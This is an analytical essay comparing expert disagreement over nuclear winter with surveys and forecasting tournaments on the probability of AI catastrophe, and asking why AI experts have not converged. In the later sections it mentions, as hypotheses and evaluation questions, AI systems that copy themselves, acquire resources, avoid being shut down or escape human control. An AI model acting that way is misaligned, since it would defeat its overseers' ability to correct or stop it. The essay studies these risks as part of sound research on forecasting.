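The theory of nuclear winter dates from the early 1980s. In 1983 Richard Turco, Toon, Carl Sagan and two colleagues, known by their initials as TTAPS, modelled a 5,000-megaton war between the superpowers. In most of their scenarios, temperatures on land stayed below freezing for months. Soviet modellers also published work on the climatic consequences that year. Critics objected that the TTAPS team had neglected clouds, treated rain crudely and guessed at the amount of fuel. Later studies in the 1980s predicted less cold than the most extreme forecasts but, as Ross recounted, still found that a superpower war would have catastrophic effects on the climate. The argument was still unsettled when the Cold War ended and most of the researchers turned to other subjects.

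Robock, Toon and others reopened the debate in 2007 by modeling a much smaller war, in which India and Pakistan each explode fifty 15-kiloton bombs. The total yield is 1.5 megatons, about one three-thousandth of that in the war modeled in 1983. They still expected about 5 million tonnes of soot to reach the stratosphere, because the soot comes from burning cities and the bombs only need to ignite them.

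Scientists at Los Alamos National Laboratory, which designs American nuclear weapons, modelled the same war in *Climate impact of a regional nuclear weapons exchange* (Reisner, D'Angelo, Koo and colleagues, 2018). They simulated the fireball, the spread of the fire and the response of the climate. The simulated fires gave off about 4 million tons of carbon, according to Mother Jones' *Even a Small Nuclear War Could Trigger a Global Apocalypse* (2019), but the carbon did not stay aloft and there was no nuclear winter.

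So the two groups differ by only about a fifth on how much soot the war would produce. Their main disagreement is over h, the share of soot that rises high enough to last. *The Impact of a Regional Nuclear Conflict between India and Pakistan* (Hess, 2020) compares the two and traces the difference to how they treated the source of the soot and what kind of fire they expected. A firestorm has a strong central updraught that can carry smoke to great heights. A wind-driven fire that moves through a city as a line sends up a weaker plume, and rain can wash out much of the smoke.

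Robock and his colleagues argued that the Los Alamos team had assumed too little fuel and too much wind, had left out the heat released when clouds form in the plume, and had stopped the fire simulation too soon. The laboratory's scientists answered in *Reply to Comment by Robock et al*. They ran more simulations with a range of fuel loads, and pointed out that their wind of 2.4 metres per second was low enough for a firestorm to form. According to a comment on the forum post *A non-alarmist model of nuclear winter*, their position is that firestorms are very unlikely even with a great deal of fuel. But the laboratory's scientists accepted that the missing cloud heat needed more work, which matters because that heat would help to lift the smoke.

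### Does the split follow the employer?

Ross, a historian, noticed that scientists' conclusions tend to vary with their employers. Those at universities and civilian laboratories have generally found that nuclear war would probably disrupt the climate severely, while those at the weapons laboratories have generally disagreed. He attributed this split to the implications for nuclear strategy. If burning an enemy's cities would also starve the attacker, a first strike is suicidal even when the enemy never fires back. Ross argued that the weapons laboratories benefit from a strategy built around first strikes, and complained that their scientists do not collaborate with university researchers who have studied the subject for decades.

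Ross's main evidence about motives is a remark that Manvendra Dubey, a Los Alamos climate scientist, made to the National Academies committee in 2023. Asked how soot settles, Dubey turned to national security and said scientists should be "very even handed". Ross took this as a preference for moderate estimates whatever the observations show. It could equally have been an ordinary request for caution, and one remark can't establish the motives of a whole laboratory.

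The laboratory's published reply to its critics is about fuel, wind and clouds, and whether those arguments are correct doesn't depend on who pays the people making them. The university scientists have political aims too. Robock and colleagues ended their article by recommending the treaty that bans nuclear weapons as a way to act on disarmament. Ross himself wrote that neither side had been politically neutral and that criticism of the civilian work was often reasonable. The pattern also has an exception. A 2020 climate study by Benjamin Wagman and colleagues, which Robock and colleagues cite in support of their results, came from Lawrence Livermore, the other main American weapons-design laboratory.

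### Two attempts at an agreed account

In a law for fiscal year 2021, Congress asked for an independent review, which the National Academies published in June 2025. The committee could see classified work on smoke from nuclear fires, but its assignment did not include fallout. It described four cases: a war between major powers with 2,000 warheads, a smaller one with 400, a regional war with 150, and a single explosion. It assumed that countries would use about half of their stockpiles, whereas some earlier studies assumed they would use everything.

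The National Academies committee did no modelling of its own and did not connect the four cases to outcomes, so its report gives no estimate of how cold the world would be after 400 explosions. It concluded that uncertainty accumulates at every step from the first detonation to the effects on society. In the final chapter, it called knowledge of the climate system "relatively robust" but found much less understanding of how fires, ecosystems and societies would behave. It recommended that several teams run their models on the same inputs and compare the results, as climate scientists already do for global warming. This would show whether the rival groups' results differ because of their models or their inputs.

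Robock and colleagues read the review as support. They wrote that the question was no longer whether nuclear war could have severe environmental effects but how to model them better. It is fair to say that it could, since both sides largely accept that enough soot in the stratosphere would cool the planet. But the review does not establish that a war with 150 warheads would put enough soot there. Robock and colleagues also called the behaviour of fires in bombed cities a key unknown, so they and Los Alamos agree on the source of the uncertainty. Little of the research that might resolve it is under way in the United States. Toon said in an October 2026 announcement that no federal agency had developed a research programme.

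The United Nations is attempting a broader assessment, its first since 1988. In November 2024, 144 states voted in committee for a scientific panel on the effects of nuclear war, according to Reaching Critical Will's *New UN panel will study the effects of nuclear war* (2024). China voted in favour, the United States abstained, and France, Russia and the United Kingdom voted against. The General Assembly adopted the resolution that December. The panel is to study effects from days to decades after a war, including radiation, which the American review left out.

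The Secretary-General appointed 21 members to the panel in July 2025. The United Nations' *Secretary-General Announces Members of Independent Scientific Panel on Effects of Nuclear War* lists Dubey of Los Alamos and Georgiy Stenchikov, who worked on one of the 1983 Soviet studies and later with Robock. It also lists Zhao Wuwen of the China Academy of Engineering Physics, which develops China's nuclear weapons. People from both sides of the dispute will therefore work on the same report, which the American laboratories and universities have seldom done.

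The panel first met in September 2025 and split into three groups, its chair explained in *Briefing by Prof. Ana María Cetto* (Cetto, 2025). One studies the physical effects, including fires and climate; another studies the harm to people, farming and ecosystems; and the third studies the knock-on effects on economies and governments. By April 2026 the panel had twenty members, according to *Side Event on the Independent Scientific Panel* (Nakamitsu, 2026), and its final report was still due in 2027. The panel's mandate is to say where scientists agree and where more research is needed, so Dubey and Stenchikov could sign the same report and still expect very different amounts of cooling from the smoke.

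## How far apart are expert estimates of AI catastrophe?

Several research groups have asked experts to estimate the chance of an AI catastrophe. The median estimates for this century range from 2% to 25%. Part of that range is real disagreement, but much of it arises because the researchers asked different kinds of people about different events, some hundreds of times deadlier than others. When forecasters answered matching questions about AI and nuclear weapons, they disagreed more about AI than about nuclear weapons on one question and almost equally about both on another.

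### The surveys of 2026

The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* reports results from the ninth round of the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), held from 19 May to 10 June 2026. LEAP surveys computer scientists, economists, technologists and the public every month, according to *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025). LEAP uses the word "expert" broadly. Its *Wave 2* (2025) lists 277 experts who answered an earlier round, of whom 97 worked at policy think tanks, 63 were computer scientists, 60 were economists and 57 came from industry.

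In the ninth round, a catastrophe meant the death of more than a tenth of the world's population within five years. Today that would be over 800 million deaths. The institute asked how likely AI was to cause such an event in two different futures. If progress is slow, AI in 2030 is still only a capable assistant to human workers. If it is rapid, AI matches or surpasses the best humans at both mental and physical tasks. The median expert gave these probabilities:

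| AI progress up to 2030 | Catastrophe by 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slow | 0.08% | 1% | 2% |
| Rapid | 1% | 5% | 10% |

Each row assumes a particular rate of AI progress, so neither is a p(doom) in the usual sense. Suppose someone accepts both medians for 2100 and thinks these are the only two possible futures. If they give rapid progress a 25% chance, their overall estimate is 4% (0.25 × 10% + 0.75 × 2%). If they give it a 75% chance, their estimate is 8%. Two experts could therefore agree exactly on how dangerous each future would be and still publish overall estimates that differ by a factor of two.

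The Forecasting Research Institute also asked about catastrophes of the same size from any cause. With rapid progress, the median expert put the chance of one by 2100 at 15% and attributed about two thirds of the total risk to AI. With slow progress, AI's share was about 30%.

Much higher figures came out the same month in *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026). The paper reports a Delphi study, in which experts answer anonymously, read one another's reasons and may then revise their answers. The researchers asked 272 experts about 24 kinds of AI risk in three rounds in late 2025. The experts came from 37 countries (IDM, *AI Risks Could Turn Catastrophic by 2030, Experts Warn*) and included staff of the British and Korean AI safety institutes and people who manage AI risks for banks and other large companies (MIT AI Risk Initiative, *Prioritizing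 the risks from Artificial Intelligence*). For each risk in their own field, the experts spread 100 points over five levels of harm, from negligible to catastrophic, to show how likely they thought each level was by 2030. MIT FutureTech has published the wording of the question.

Assuming that organizations carry on as they are, the experts gave 18 of the 24 risks at least a 10% chance of catastrophic harm within five years. The highest average estimate was 21.5%, for AI systems with dangerous capabilities such as deception or weapons design, followed by 21.0% for weapons and cyberattacks and 18.0% for the concentration of power. When the experts assumed instead that governments and companies make cost-effective efforts to reduce the risks, the first two averages fell to about 12%.

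These estimates are higher than LEAP's 0.08% to 1% for the same year, but they cover much milder events. In the Delphi study, a catastrophe meant more than a million deaths, more than $100 billion in losses, or civilization-scale damage to something like democracy or privacy. LEAP's threshold was about 800 times as many deaths, and $100 billion in losses represents even less human harm than a million deaths. LEAP also asked about a smaller kind of AI disaster, for which $100 billion in damage would be enough, and its median expert thought one more likely than not by 2050. The same event could therefore count as a catastrophe in the Delphi study but only as the smaller disaster in LEAP.

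Saeri and colleagues described their figures as averages of experts' beliefs, not measured frequencies, and warned that their more lenient definition made comparison with forecasting tournaments difficult. The estimates for the 24 risks can't be added together, because one disaster could count under several of them. The 95% interval around the highest average, 16.9% to 26.4%, shows how uncertain that average is, and individual experts could be much farther apart. When the panel members named their three greatest concerns, only 26.8% included weapons and cyberattacks, the most common choice.

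The most pessimistic survey answers of the year came from people who work on the problem full time. In February 2026 the organizers of the Summit on Existential Security, a small meeting for leaders in the effort to prevent human extinction, asked attendees for the probability of human extinction or permanent disempowerment before 2100. Among the 59 who let the organizers publish their answers, the median was 25% and the mean was 34%. The middle half of the answers ran from 14% to 50%, and all of them fell between 5% and 95%.

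The question covered any cause, so even this is not strictly an estimate about AI. Attendees also interpreted "disempowerment" differently. One put extinction below 10% but saw a significant chance of disempowerment, which they thought might not be bad. Another did not count a future as disempowerment if human preferences kept a major influence over it. People also seldom spend their careers on a danger they consider negligible. A critic in the same field objected that the organizers had invited people partly for sharing a particular outlook, and one organizer replied that this was fair for an event about such risks. The 25% is good evidence of this community's views but not of AI researchers' views in general. Even so, estimates from people selected for similar concerns differed by as much as 90 percentage points.

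### The tournament of 2022 and the survey of 2023

Superforecasters (generalist forecasters with a measured record of accuracy on short-term questions) have given much lower estimates than specialists. The largest direct comparison is the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, which ran from June to October 2022 with 89 superforecasters and 80 experts. It used the definition of catastrophe that LEAP later adopted. The median AI expert gave a 12% chance that AI would cause such a catastrophe by 2100, and the median superforecaster gave 2.13%. For extinction, which the organizers defined as fewer than 5,000 people left alive, the medians were 3% and 0.38%.

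Participants worked in teams, wrote out their reasons and could win prizes for arguments that helped others. Because nobody can check forecasts for 2100 in time to pay the winners, the organizers also rewarded participants for predicting each other's answers. *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* (Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) found that after four months of discussion, neither side had materially changed the other's views.

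These figures are easy to confuse with the tournament's totals for all causes, which include nuclear war and pandemics. *Announcing "Forecasting Existential Risks"* reports that the median expert gave a 20% chance of catastrophe and a 6% chance of extinction by 2100, while the median superforecaster gave 9% and 1%. Quoting the 6% as a forecast about AI would double the experts' estimate.

Short-term forecasts have not yet shown which group to trust. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* checked 38 questions that had resolved by mid-2025 and found superforecasters and experts about equally accurate overall. This doesn't prove that they are equally accurate over eighty years rather than three, but neither group has the better track record that would be the simplest reason to prefer its estimate.

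In autumn 2023, a team led by Katja Grace ran the best-known survey of AI researchers. They wrote to about 20,000 people who had published in six leading AI venues, and 2,778 took part. The team randomly gave each participant one of three questions about human extinction "or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment". The last column shows how many percentage points the middle half of the answers covered.

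| What AI might cause | People asked | Median | Mean | Width of the middle half |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Extinction or disempowerment through future AI advances | 1,321 | 5% | 16.2% | 19 points |
| The same, within the next 100 years | 655 | 5% | 14.4% | 19.9 points |
| The same, because humans cannot control advanced AI | 661 | 10% | 19.4% | 29 points |

In a separate question, all respondents estimated how good or bad the long-run result would be if machines one day outperformed humans at every task. The median chance they gave to an "extremely bad" outcome, such as extinction, was 5%, and the mean was 9%. The team had asked nearly the same question in 2016 and 2022, and the medians had barely changed. The team ran the survey again in 2024, but AI Impacts' *FAQ*, Grace's account of the method, listed the results as "coming soon". Of the surveys since, LEAP's is the closest to an update,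 but it covers different people and a different event.

### What distorts the figures

The 2023 results contain a contradiction. Any catastrophe that happens because humans cannot control advanced AI is also a catastrophe caused by advances in AI, so the narrower event can't be more likely. Yet the researchers asked about the narrower event gave a median of 10%, while those asked about the broader one gave 5%. The surveyors had assigned people to the groups at random, so the groups should have held similar views, and the 2022 survey had produced the same two medians. Naming a cause probably made the event easier to picture. Whatever the reason, adding a few words doubled the median, and that difference is as large as many of the differences between surveys.

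The answer format can matter far more. In a separate experiment with members of the public, the tournament's organizers found that the median estimate of extinction risk fell from 5% to about 1 in 15 million when the question included examples of rare events, such as being killed by lightning, and asked for an answer in the form "1 in X". If AI researchers have as little practice with small probabilities, some of their 5% answers may mean little more than "unlikely, but possible".

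AI Impacts doubts that this explains its results. Grace argued that someone who believed the chance was one in a million and felt obliged to enter a whole number would choose 0% or 1% rather than 5%. Many respondents also gave 10%, 20% or more, and it would be strange if all of them had meant tiny fractions. This is a fair defence of the 2023 median, but it gives less reason to trust the precision of the answers, since a person who can move from 5% to 1 in 15 million has no settled probability in mind.

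Estimates also depend on the time horizon. LEAP's median for rapid progress rises tenfold between 2030 and 2100, so two forecasters who agree will still give very different figures if one is thinking about the next few years and the other about the century. In the 2023 survey, however, adding a limit of 100 years left the median at 5% and lowered the mean by less than two percentage points, apparently because most respondents who expected a catastrophe expected it within that time.

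Medians also don't show how worried the most worried people are. If five researchers answer 0%, 1%, 5%, 20% and 80%, the median is 5% and the mean is about 21%. If the last researcher's answer drops to 20%, the mean falls to about 9% but the median doesn't change. The real 2023 answers were similarly skewed, with a mean more than three times the median on the main question. The median is the better guide to what a typical researcher thinks. An official weighing an expected loss, as in the invented city whose analysts disagreed about the chance of attack, has reason to look at the mean too, although a handful of careless answers near 100% can raise it considerably.

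Estimates also depend on who is asked. In the 2022 tournament, AI experts put the chance of catastrophe by 2100 at 12%. Four years later, LEAP's experts gave the same kind of event a 10% chance, even assuming rapid progress. The lower figure is more likely to reflect a different panel, with more economists and policy researchers, than specialists becoming less worried after four years of fast progress. The tournament had drawn many of its experts from one intellectual circle. About 42% of them had attended meetings of effective altruism, a philanthropic movement that ranks AI among the main threats to humanity, compared with 9% of the superforecasters. About half the experts also dropped out before the end, compared with a fifth of the superforecasters, and those who stayed may not have been typical.

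### The critics and their answers

The 2023 survey has drawn more criticism than any other, partly because newspaper headlines reported its median as a 5% chance of extinction. Thomas Dietterich, a former president of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, declined to take part after reading the questions. In Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks*, he said that many of them came from an "AI-doomer" perspective. Some required respondents to assume that machines would one day outperform humans at everything, which not every researcher accepts. Tim van Erven of the University of Amsterdam took part but later regretted it, because the questions invited speculation about extinction without specifying how it would happen.

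Other criticism concerned who ran the survey and who answered it. Scientific American noted that AI Impacts had received money from funders linked to effective altruism. Margaret Mitchell, chief ethics scientist at Hugging Face, complained that the invitations had not gone to the main AI ethics conferences. She also suspected that people who reply to such requests have less email to answer or a view they want heard, and are therefore more junior on average.

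Grace has responded to the criticism that participation was biased. The invitation mentioned only the future of AI progress, so most people could not have known that extinction would come up. About 95% of those who answered at least one question finished the survey, so few sceptics could have quit partway through. The response rate was about 15%, compared with 4% for a similar survey of AI researchers. AI Impacts also compared respondents with non-respondents. Women were less likely to respond and tended to expect less extreme outcomes, but they made up only about a tenth of the people invited. Researchers who had studied in Asia as undergraduates were also less likely to respond, and they were more worried than average, so having fewer of them would have lowered the survey's estimate of the risk.

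Respondents who had thought "a little" or "very little" about the social effects of smarter-than-human machines gave a median of 5%, the same as the whole group. This is Grace's best evidence, because campaigners who rushed to take part can't have produced that number. But it also supports Dietterich, who doubted that most respondents had carried out a careful risk analysis. The matching medians suggest that 5% is a natural answer for people who think a disaster is unlikely but can't rule it out.

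The two sides are closer on some points than the headlines suggested. Grace acknowledges that the forecasts are inconsistent and unreliable, and that it isn't clear how many respondents had literal extinction in mind, as some wrote in that they were worried about other things. She defends the survey on the narrower ground that its thousands of answers disprove an earlier claim that nobody who works in AI takes the danger seriously. Between 41% and 51% of the researchers, depending on the question, put the chance of extinction or something comparable at 10% or more. The survey is good evidence that worry is widespread in the field, but it does little to establish that the true probability is anywhere near 5%.

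### Estimates with names attached

The most widely circulated public estimates come from individuals. A September 2026 Axios round-up listed Roman Yampolskiy, an AI safety researcher, as the most pessimistic, at 99.99%. Elon Musk had estimated around 20%. Dario Amodei of Anthropic estimated a 10% to 25% chance of a catastrophic outcome, which overlaps with Hinton's 10% to 20%.

Sceptics are harder to place on such a list because many refuse to give a number. LeCun considers any figure a wild guess and would only compare AI with nuclear war. Bender rejects the scenarios altogether, and van Erven calls talk of extinction "baseless speculation". A table of named estimates therefore leans towards people who think the question makes sense, most of whom are worried. The best source for sceptics' numbers is the Forecasting Research Institute's *Results from an Adversarial Collaboration on AI Risk*,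 which brought together 22 people chosen because they disagreed. The concerned group put the chance of an AI-caused existential catastrophe by 2100 at 20%, and the sceptical group put it at 0.12%.

Individual forecasts in the tournament varied widely, even though everyone was forecasting the same event by the same date. Excluding seven people who answered exactly zero, the middle 90% of participants put the chance of extinction from AI by 2100 anywhere from about one in a million to 37%. The participants included superforecasters as well as experts, and some of the lowest answers may reflect little effort, as several participants complained. But a government that consulted a few of these people at random could hear from one that the danger was negligible and from another that it was greater than one in three.

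### The same question about nuclear war

The tournament's participants also forecast nuclear catastrophe and extinction using the same definitions and dates, so their nuclear and AI forecasts can be compared directly. The Forecasting Research Institute reported medians for 88 superforecasters and 13 nuclear experts.

A later survey of a larger group of specialists, *Can Humanity Achieve a Century of Nuclear Peace?* (Williams, Karger and colleagues, 2024), asked 110 nuclear experts for the probability that nuclear weapons would kill more than 10 million people within a five-year period by 2045. Participants needed at least five years of relevant experience, or two years and a graduate degree. To get a range of opinion, the researchers asked people to nominate two colleagues who would largely agree with them and two who would largely disagree. The median expert answered 5%, and the middle half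 of the answers ran from 1% to 18.5%.

The first six rows of the table below come from the tournament. The last two compare the 110 nuclear experts with the 655 AI researchers who estimated the chance of extinction or disempowerment within 100 years.

| Measure | Nuclear weapons | AI |
|---|---|---|
| Catastrophe by 2100, median expert in the field | 8% | 12% |
| Catastrophe by 2100, median superforecaster | 4% | 2.13% |
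| Experts' figure divided by superforecasters' | 2.0 | 5.6 |
| Extinction by 2100, median expert in the field | 0.55% | 3% |
| Extinction by 2100, median superforecaster | 0.074% | 0.38% |
| Experts' figure divided by superforecasters' | 7.4 | 7.9 |
| Larger surveys of specialists, median | 5% | 5% |
| Larger surveys of specialists, width of the middle half | 17.5 points | 19.9 points |

For catastrophe, the gap between experts and superforecasters was almost three times as wide for AI as for nuclear weapons. The Forecasting Research Institute also found less disagreement about nuclear risks overall. For extinction, though, the two gaps were nearly the same, probably because of nuclear winter. A war could kill a tenth of humanity through explosions, fire and the collapse of supplies, but it could hardly leave fewer than 5,000 survivors unless the climate collapsed everywhere, including on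 remote islands and in the far south. Forecasters who roughly agreed on the chance of war could still differ greatly on extinction, depending on whether they believed the climate models, which are disputed over how high soot rises. Participants named those models as a major reason for their disagreement.

The last two rows show that specialists in nuclear policy, who can look up the effects of a one-megaton bomb in a handbook, disagree nearly as widely as AI researchers when asked to forecast a catastrophe. A quarter of the nuclear specialists thought the chance was 1% or less, and another quarter thought it was 18.5% or more. Superforecasters were again lower, with a median of 1% and a middle half from 0.15% to 2.3%. In a parallel survey of 401 members of the public, the median was 10%. These two rows are harder to interpret because the events differ so much in severity and date, and they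 can't show that AI and nuclear weapons are equally dangerous.

Which danger is rated greater also depends on who is asked and whether the question is about catastrophe or extinction. Superforecasters in the tournament thought a nuclear catastrophe by 2100 almost twice as likely as an AI catastrophe, which matches the direction of LeCun's comparison but not its size. The median AI expert, by contrast, gave a higher probability of AI catastrophe than the median nuclear expert gave of nuclear catastrophe. Experts and superforecasters gave very different probabilities of extinction from either cause, but in both groups the figure for AI was about five times the figure for nuclear weapons.

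Nuclear forecasts are no more consistent than those about AI. In 2022 the median superforecaster gave a 1.83% chance that nuclear weapons would kill more than a tenth of humanity by 2050. Two years later Williams and colleagues asked a smaller group of superforecasters about an event with a death toll some eighty times lower, by 2045, and the median was only 1%. The less deadly event should be more likely, and a deadline five years earlier can hardly explain the lower estimate. Changes in the panel or in the news may explain it, since the first forecasts were made in the months after Russia invaded Ukraine. In the later survey, the researchers had to discard at least one forecast from 50 of the 151 experts and superforecasters because it contradicted that person's other answers or written reasons.

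Experience is supposed to be the great advantage of the nuclear field, but it settles surprisingly little here. By 2022 the world had gone 77 years without a nuclear catastrophe as the tournament defined it. Some participants applied the "rule of three", a statistical shortcut for events that have never happened. If the chance of the event is p each year, the chance of seeing none in n years is (1 − p)^n. Setting this equal to 5% gives the highest yearly risk that the record does not make implausible:

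p ≈ 3 / n

For 77 years, that is about 3.9% a year. At that rate, a catastrophe would be about 95% likely over the following 77 years. The peaceful record is therefore compatible with almost any probability of catastrophe this century.

Forecasters tried to narrow the range in other ways. Some counted Hiroshima and Nagasaki as one or two hostile uses in 77 years, while others excluded them because they happened during a world war. Some added up near misses such as the Cuban missile crisis and guessed how likely each had been to end in war. One team told the Forecasting Research Institute that the choice of starting point alone could change the result by "an order of magnitude, or even more".

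Earlier forecasts have not been tested much either. In 2005 the American senator Richard Lugar asked 79 specialists in proliferation and national security about the chance of a nuclear attack somewhere in the world within ten years, and the median answer was 20%. No attack occurred, but that was the most likely outcome whether the true chance was 20% or 1%.

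## Why have AI experts not converged as weapons scientists did?

Nuclear specialists disagree almost as widely as AI researchers when they forecast a catastrophe, so a field's maturity can't fully explain why its experts agree. Agreement depends largely on whether experts can test the claims they dispute.

The scientists who studied blast were all predicting the same well-defined event, a bomb of known yield exploding at a known height. They could test a prediction by setting off another bomb and measuring the result. The cube-root law let them apply measurements at one yield to bombs of other sizes. Soviet scientists had their own bombs and instruments, so they could catch American mistakes independently. The Trinity test alone ruled out most of the range of yields that scientists had forecast. Weapons scientists agree much less about effects they can't test, such as how high soot would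 rise from a burning modern city.

The closest thing AI has to a weapons test is an evaluation, in which a developer or an outside group gives a model a set of tasks and records what it can do or how it behaves. Rival researchers can check one another's measurements by rerunning public evaluations on any model they have access to. But an evaluation describes a system that its maker may replace within months, whereas a blast measurement from the 1950s still holds for a bomb of the same yield. The best score on FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, rose from 40% at the end of 2025 to 94% by September 2026, according to *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (Todd, 2026).

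A bigger obstacle is that AI has no equivalent of the cube-root law. No accepted rule converts a score in mathematics or any other subject into a probability of catastrophe. *The Economics of p(doom)* fits its component values to experts' published guesses, so its totals can't be used to check those guesses.

### Eight weeks of argument

Experts who lack a decisive test might still persuade one another by talking. *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, by Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, reported the most thorough attempt, the adversarial collaboration that ended with estimates of 20% and 0.12%. It brought together 11 people worried about AI and 11 sceptics for eight weeks in April and May 2023. Nine of the sceptics were superforecasters and two were domain experts. The concerned group were AI safety researchers and generalists who knew the subject well. Staff at Open Philanthropy, the foundation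 that paid for the project, suggested some of them.

The sceptics began by reading essays on why AI might be an existential risk. Every two weeks, each participant had a video call with someone from the other side, and the two had to summarize each other's views. The median sceptic spent 80 hours on the project and the median concerned participant spent 31. The project defined an existential catastrophe as human extinction, or a collapse that kept the population below one million or the world economy below $1 trillion a year for at least a million years.

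| Median forecast | Sceptics | Concerned |
|---|---|---|
| AI causes existential catastrophe by 2100, at the start | 0.10% | 25% |
| The same, at the end | 0.12% | 20% |
| AI kills more than 60% of humanity by 2100 | 1% | 32% |
| AI outperforms people at over 95% of economically relevant cognitive work by 2100 | 90% | 88% |
| Year AI displaces humans as the main force shaping the future | 2450 | 2045 |

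Six of the concerned participants lowered their estimates and none raised theirs. But three of the six attributed the change to how governments and the public had responded to AI that spring, after OpenAI released GPT-4, rather than to anything the sceptics had told them. At the end, the lowest estimate in the concerned group (2.4%) was still above the highest among the sceptics (2%).

Misunderstanding doesn't seem to explain the disagreement. In a closing survey, each side listed the other's best arguments much as the other side had put them. The sceptics often pointed out that killing every last person would be hard, but the groups were still far apart on whether AI would kill 60% of humanity.

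Both groups also expected very capable AI to be developed, with closing medians of 88% in the concerned group and 90% among the sceptics. If a catastrophe requires such an AI, the closing medians imply that the chance of catastrophe once it exists was about 23% for the concerned group (20% ÷ 88%) and about 0.13% for the sceptics (0.12% ÷ 90%). Almost all of their disagreement was about what would happen after such an AI was developed.

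### Evidence that would change their minds

The organizers and participants came up with about 250 ideas for questions whose answers would be known by 2030, looking for ones that would bring the two sides closer. The best was whether METR, which tests AI models for dangerous abilities, or a similar group would conclude by the end of 2030 that leading models can, outside the laboratory, copy themselves, acquire resources and avoid being shut down. The median sceptic gave this a 1% chance and the median concerned participant 25%.

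A consistent forecaster's estimate today must equal the average of the estimates they would hold after learning the answer, weighted by how likely each answer is:

P(U) = P(C) × P(U | C) + (1 − P(C)) × P(U | not C)

A concerned participant with the alias Yael saw a 31.5% chance that METR would find the dangerous abilities. Yael would put the risk of catastrophe at 30.5% if METR found them and 19.4% if it did not, for a weighted average of 22.9%. A sceptic called Blake would stay close to 0.2% either way. The gap between them would grow from about 23 percentage points to 30 if METR found the abilities and shrink to 19 if it did not, which both thought more likely. By Rosenberg and colleagues' measure, learning the result would close about 5% of the gap on average.

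Arithmetic explains some of this, because a person whose estimate is 0.1% can't consistently expect more than a one-in-ten chance of raising it to 1%. The sceptics were therefore unlikely to move far on any question about the next few years. But participants also disagreed about what the evidence would mean. Some of the concerned group would have found METR's discovery reassuring, since it would show that evaluators can catch dangerous abilities in time. When the organizers asked about a year of world economic growth above 15% before 2070, ten participants said it would raise their estimate of catastrophe, eight said it would lower it and four said it would make no difference. Both the sceptics and the concerned group were split, whereas everyone who studies blast agrees that a bigger bomb does more damage.

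The most informative question for each group was whether people like themselves would change their minds. If three of five named researchers in AI alignment (the effort to make AI systems pursue the goals people intend) halved their estimates, the concerned group's median would fall from 25% to 6%. Seven of the nine sceptics who answered that question would not change their estimates.

Over a longer period, the two groups were much closer. The sceptics saw a 30% chance, and the concerned group a 40% chance, that AI would cause at least one of several very bad outcomes in the next thousand years, such as extinction, the loss of half the population or very low well-being. They differed about when this would happen. The concerned group put the chance at 35% before 2100 and 1% between 2200 and 3023, while the sceptics put it at 7.6% and 20% for the same periods. The sceptics expected a long delay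 between AI that can do most mental work and AI that can take control, because a few important tasks would still need people and robots would improve slowly. So the groups mainly disagreed about the decades after 2030, and no evaluation in the next few years can settle that disagreement.

### Tool or agent

For *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, Severin Field asked 111 AI researchers and engineers how well they knew certain ideas and whether they agreed with nine statements about AI. Their answers formed two clusters. People who saw AI as a controllable tool tended to believe that future systems would have no goals of their own, that people could always switch them off and that others overstated the catastrophic risks. People who saw AI as an uncontrollable agent expected advanced systems to develop a drive for self-preservation.

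Many of the experts did not know the ideas behind the second view. Only 21% knew at least a fair amount about instrumental convergence, the hypothesis that agents with very different goals would all seek resources and try to avoid being shut down, and 63% had never heard of it or had heard only the name. Scalable oversight means supervising AI systems more capable than their supervisors. Among those familiar with it, 15% agreed that we can always turn off a misbehaving AI, compared with 41% of the rest.

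Field suggested that scepticism may come more from unfamiliarity with this literature than from disagreement with it, but his evidence is thin. Knowing about instrumental convergence had a correlation of −0.23 with thinking that people overstate the risks, which accounts for only about 5% of the variation in opinion (0.23² ≈ 0.05). About one in ten of the people he contacted replied, and most of the safety researchers came from a single fellowship programme. He also gave each participant one of four short readings, ranging from a warning by Stuart Russell to a magazine article that did not mention existential risk, and opinions changed little whichever they read.

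The sceptics in the adversarial collaboration had much longer to learn the arguments, and their median estimate rose by 0.02 percentage points. Unfamiliarity may explain why some engineers dismiss the subject, but it can't explain why well-informed sceptics remain sceptical. The two camps in Field's survey also overlapped. 77% agreed that technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks and 43% thought people overstate those risks, so at least about a fifth must have agreed with both.

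### Four explanations

Another explanation is that AI is an immature science. *But experts don't all agree about the risks!*, an online supplement to Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, argues that experts in a mature technical field don't disagree this much about how a machine works. AI companies can still "grow" powerful systems by training them, without understanding how they work inside. Immaturity is usually more reassuring, since physicists who were still arguing about the nature of matter could not have built a bomb.

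This is a good reason not to treat disagreement as a sign of safety. The supplement's comparison with physicists is weaker. It supposes that about 100 in 100 Manhattan Project scientists would have said that global thermonuclear war carried a substantial risk of global catastrophe. That is a judgement about what a war would do if it happened, while the AI experts are also asked whether the disaster will happen. The supplement also concedes that disagreement doesn't prove the book's thesis. An immature field can overestimate a danger as easily as underestimate it.

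Rosenberg and colleagues found that different starting assumptions explained more of the disagreement. The sceptics assumed that the world usually changes slowly. The concerned group started from the observation that the arrival of a more intelligent species, such as humans, has often led to the extinction of others. They also gave more weight to theoretical arguments with several steps, which the sceptics distrusted without a real example.

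Repeated tests can overcome such differences, and weapons scientists could keep testing until their first guesses no longer mattered. Under Bayes' rule, a person's odds after seeing some evidence are their earlier odds multiplied by how many times more likely the evidence is if the danger is real than if it is not. A finding that is ten times as likely if the danger is real would raise a 0.1% estimate to about 1% and a 25% estimate to about 77%, so the two people would at first be further apart. After four such findings, they would be at about 91% and 99.97%.

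This works only if both people read the evidence the same way. In the collaboration, if METR made its finding, the median sceptic would have raised their estimate from 0.1% to 1%, while the concerned group's median would have stayed at 25%.

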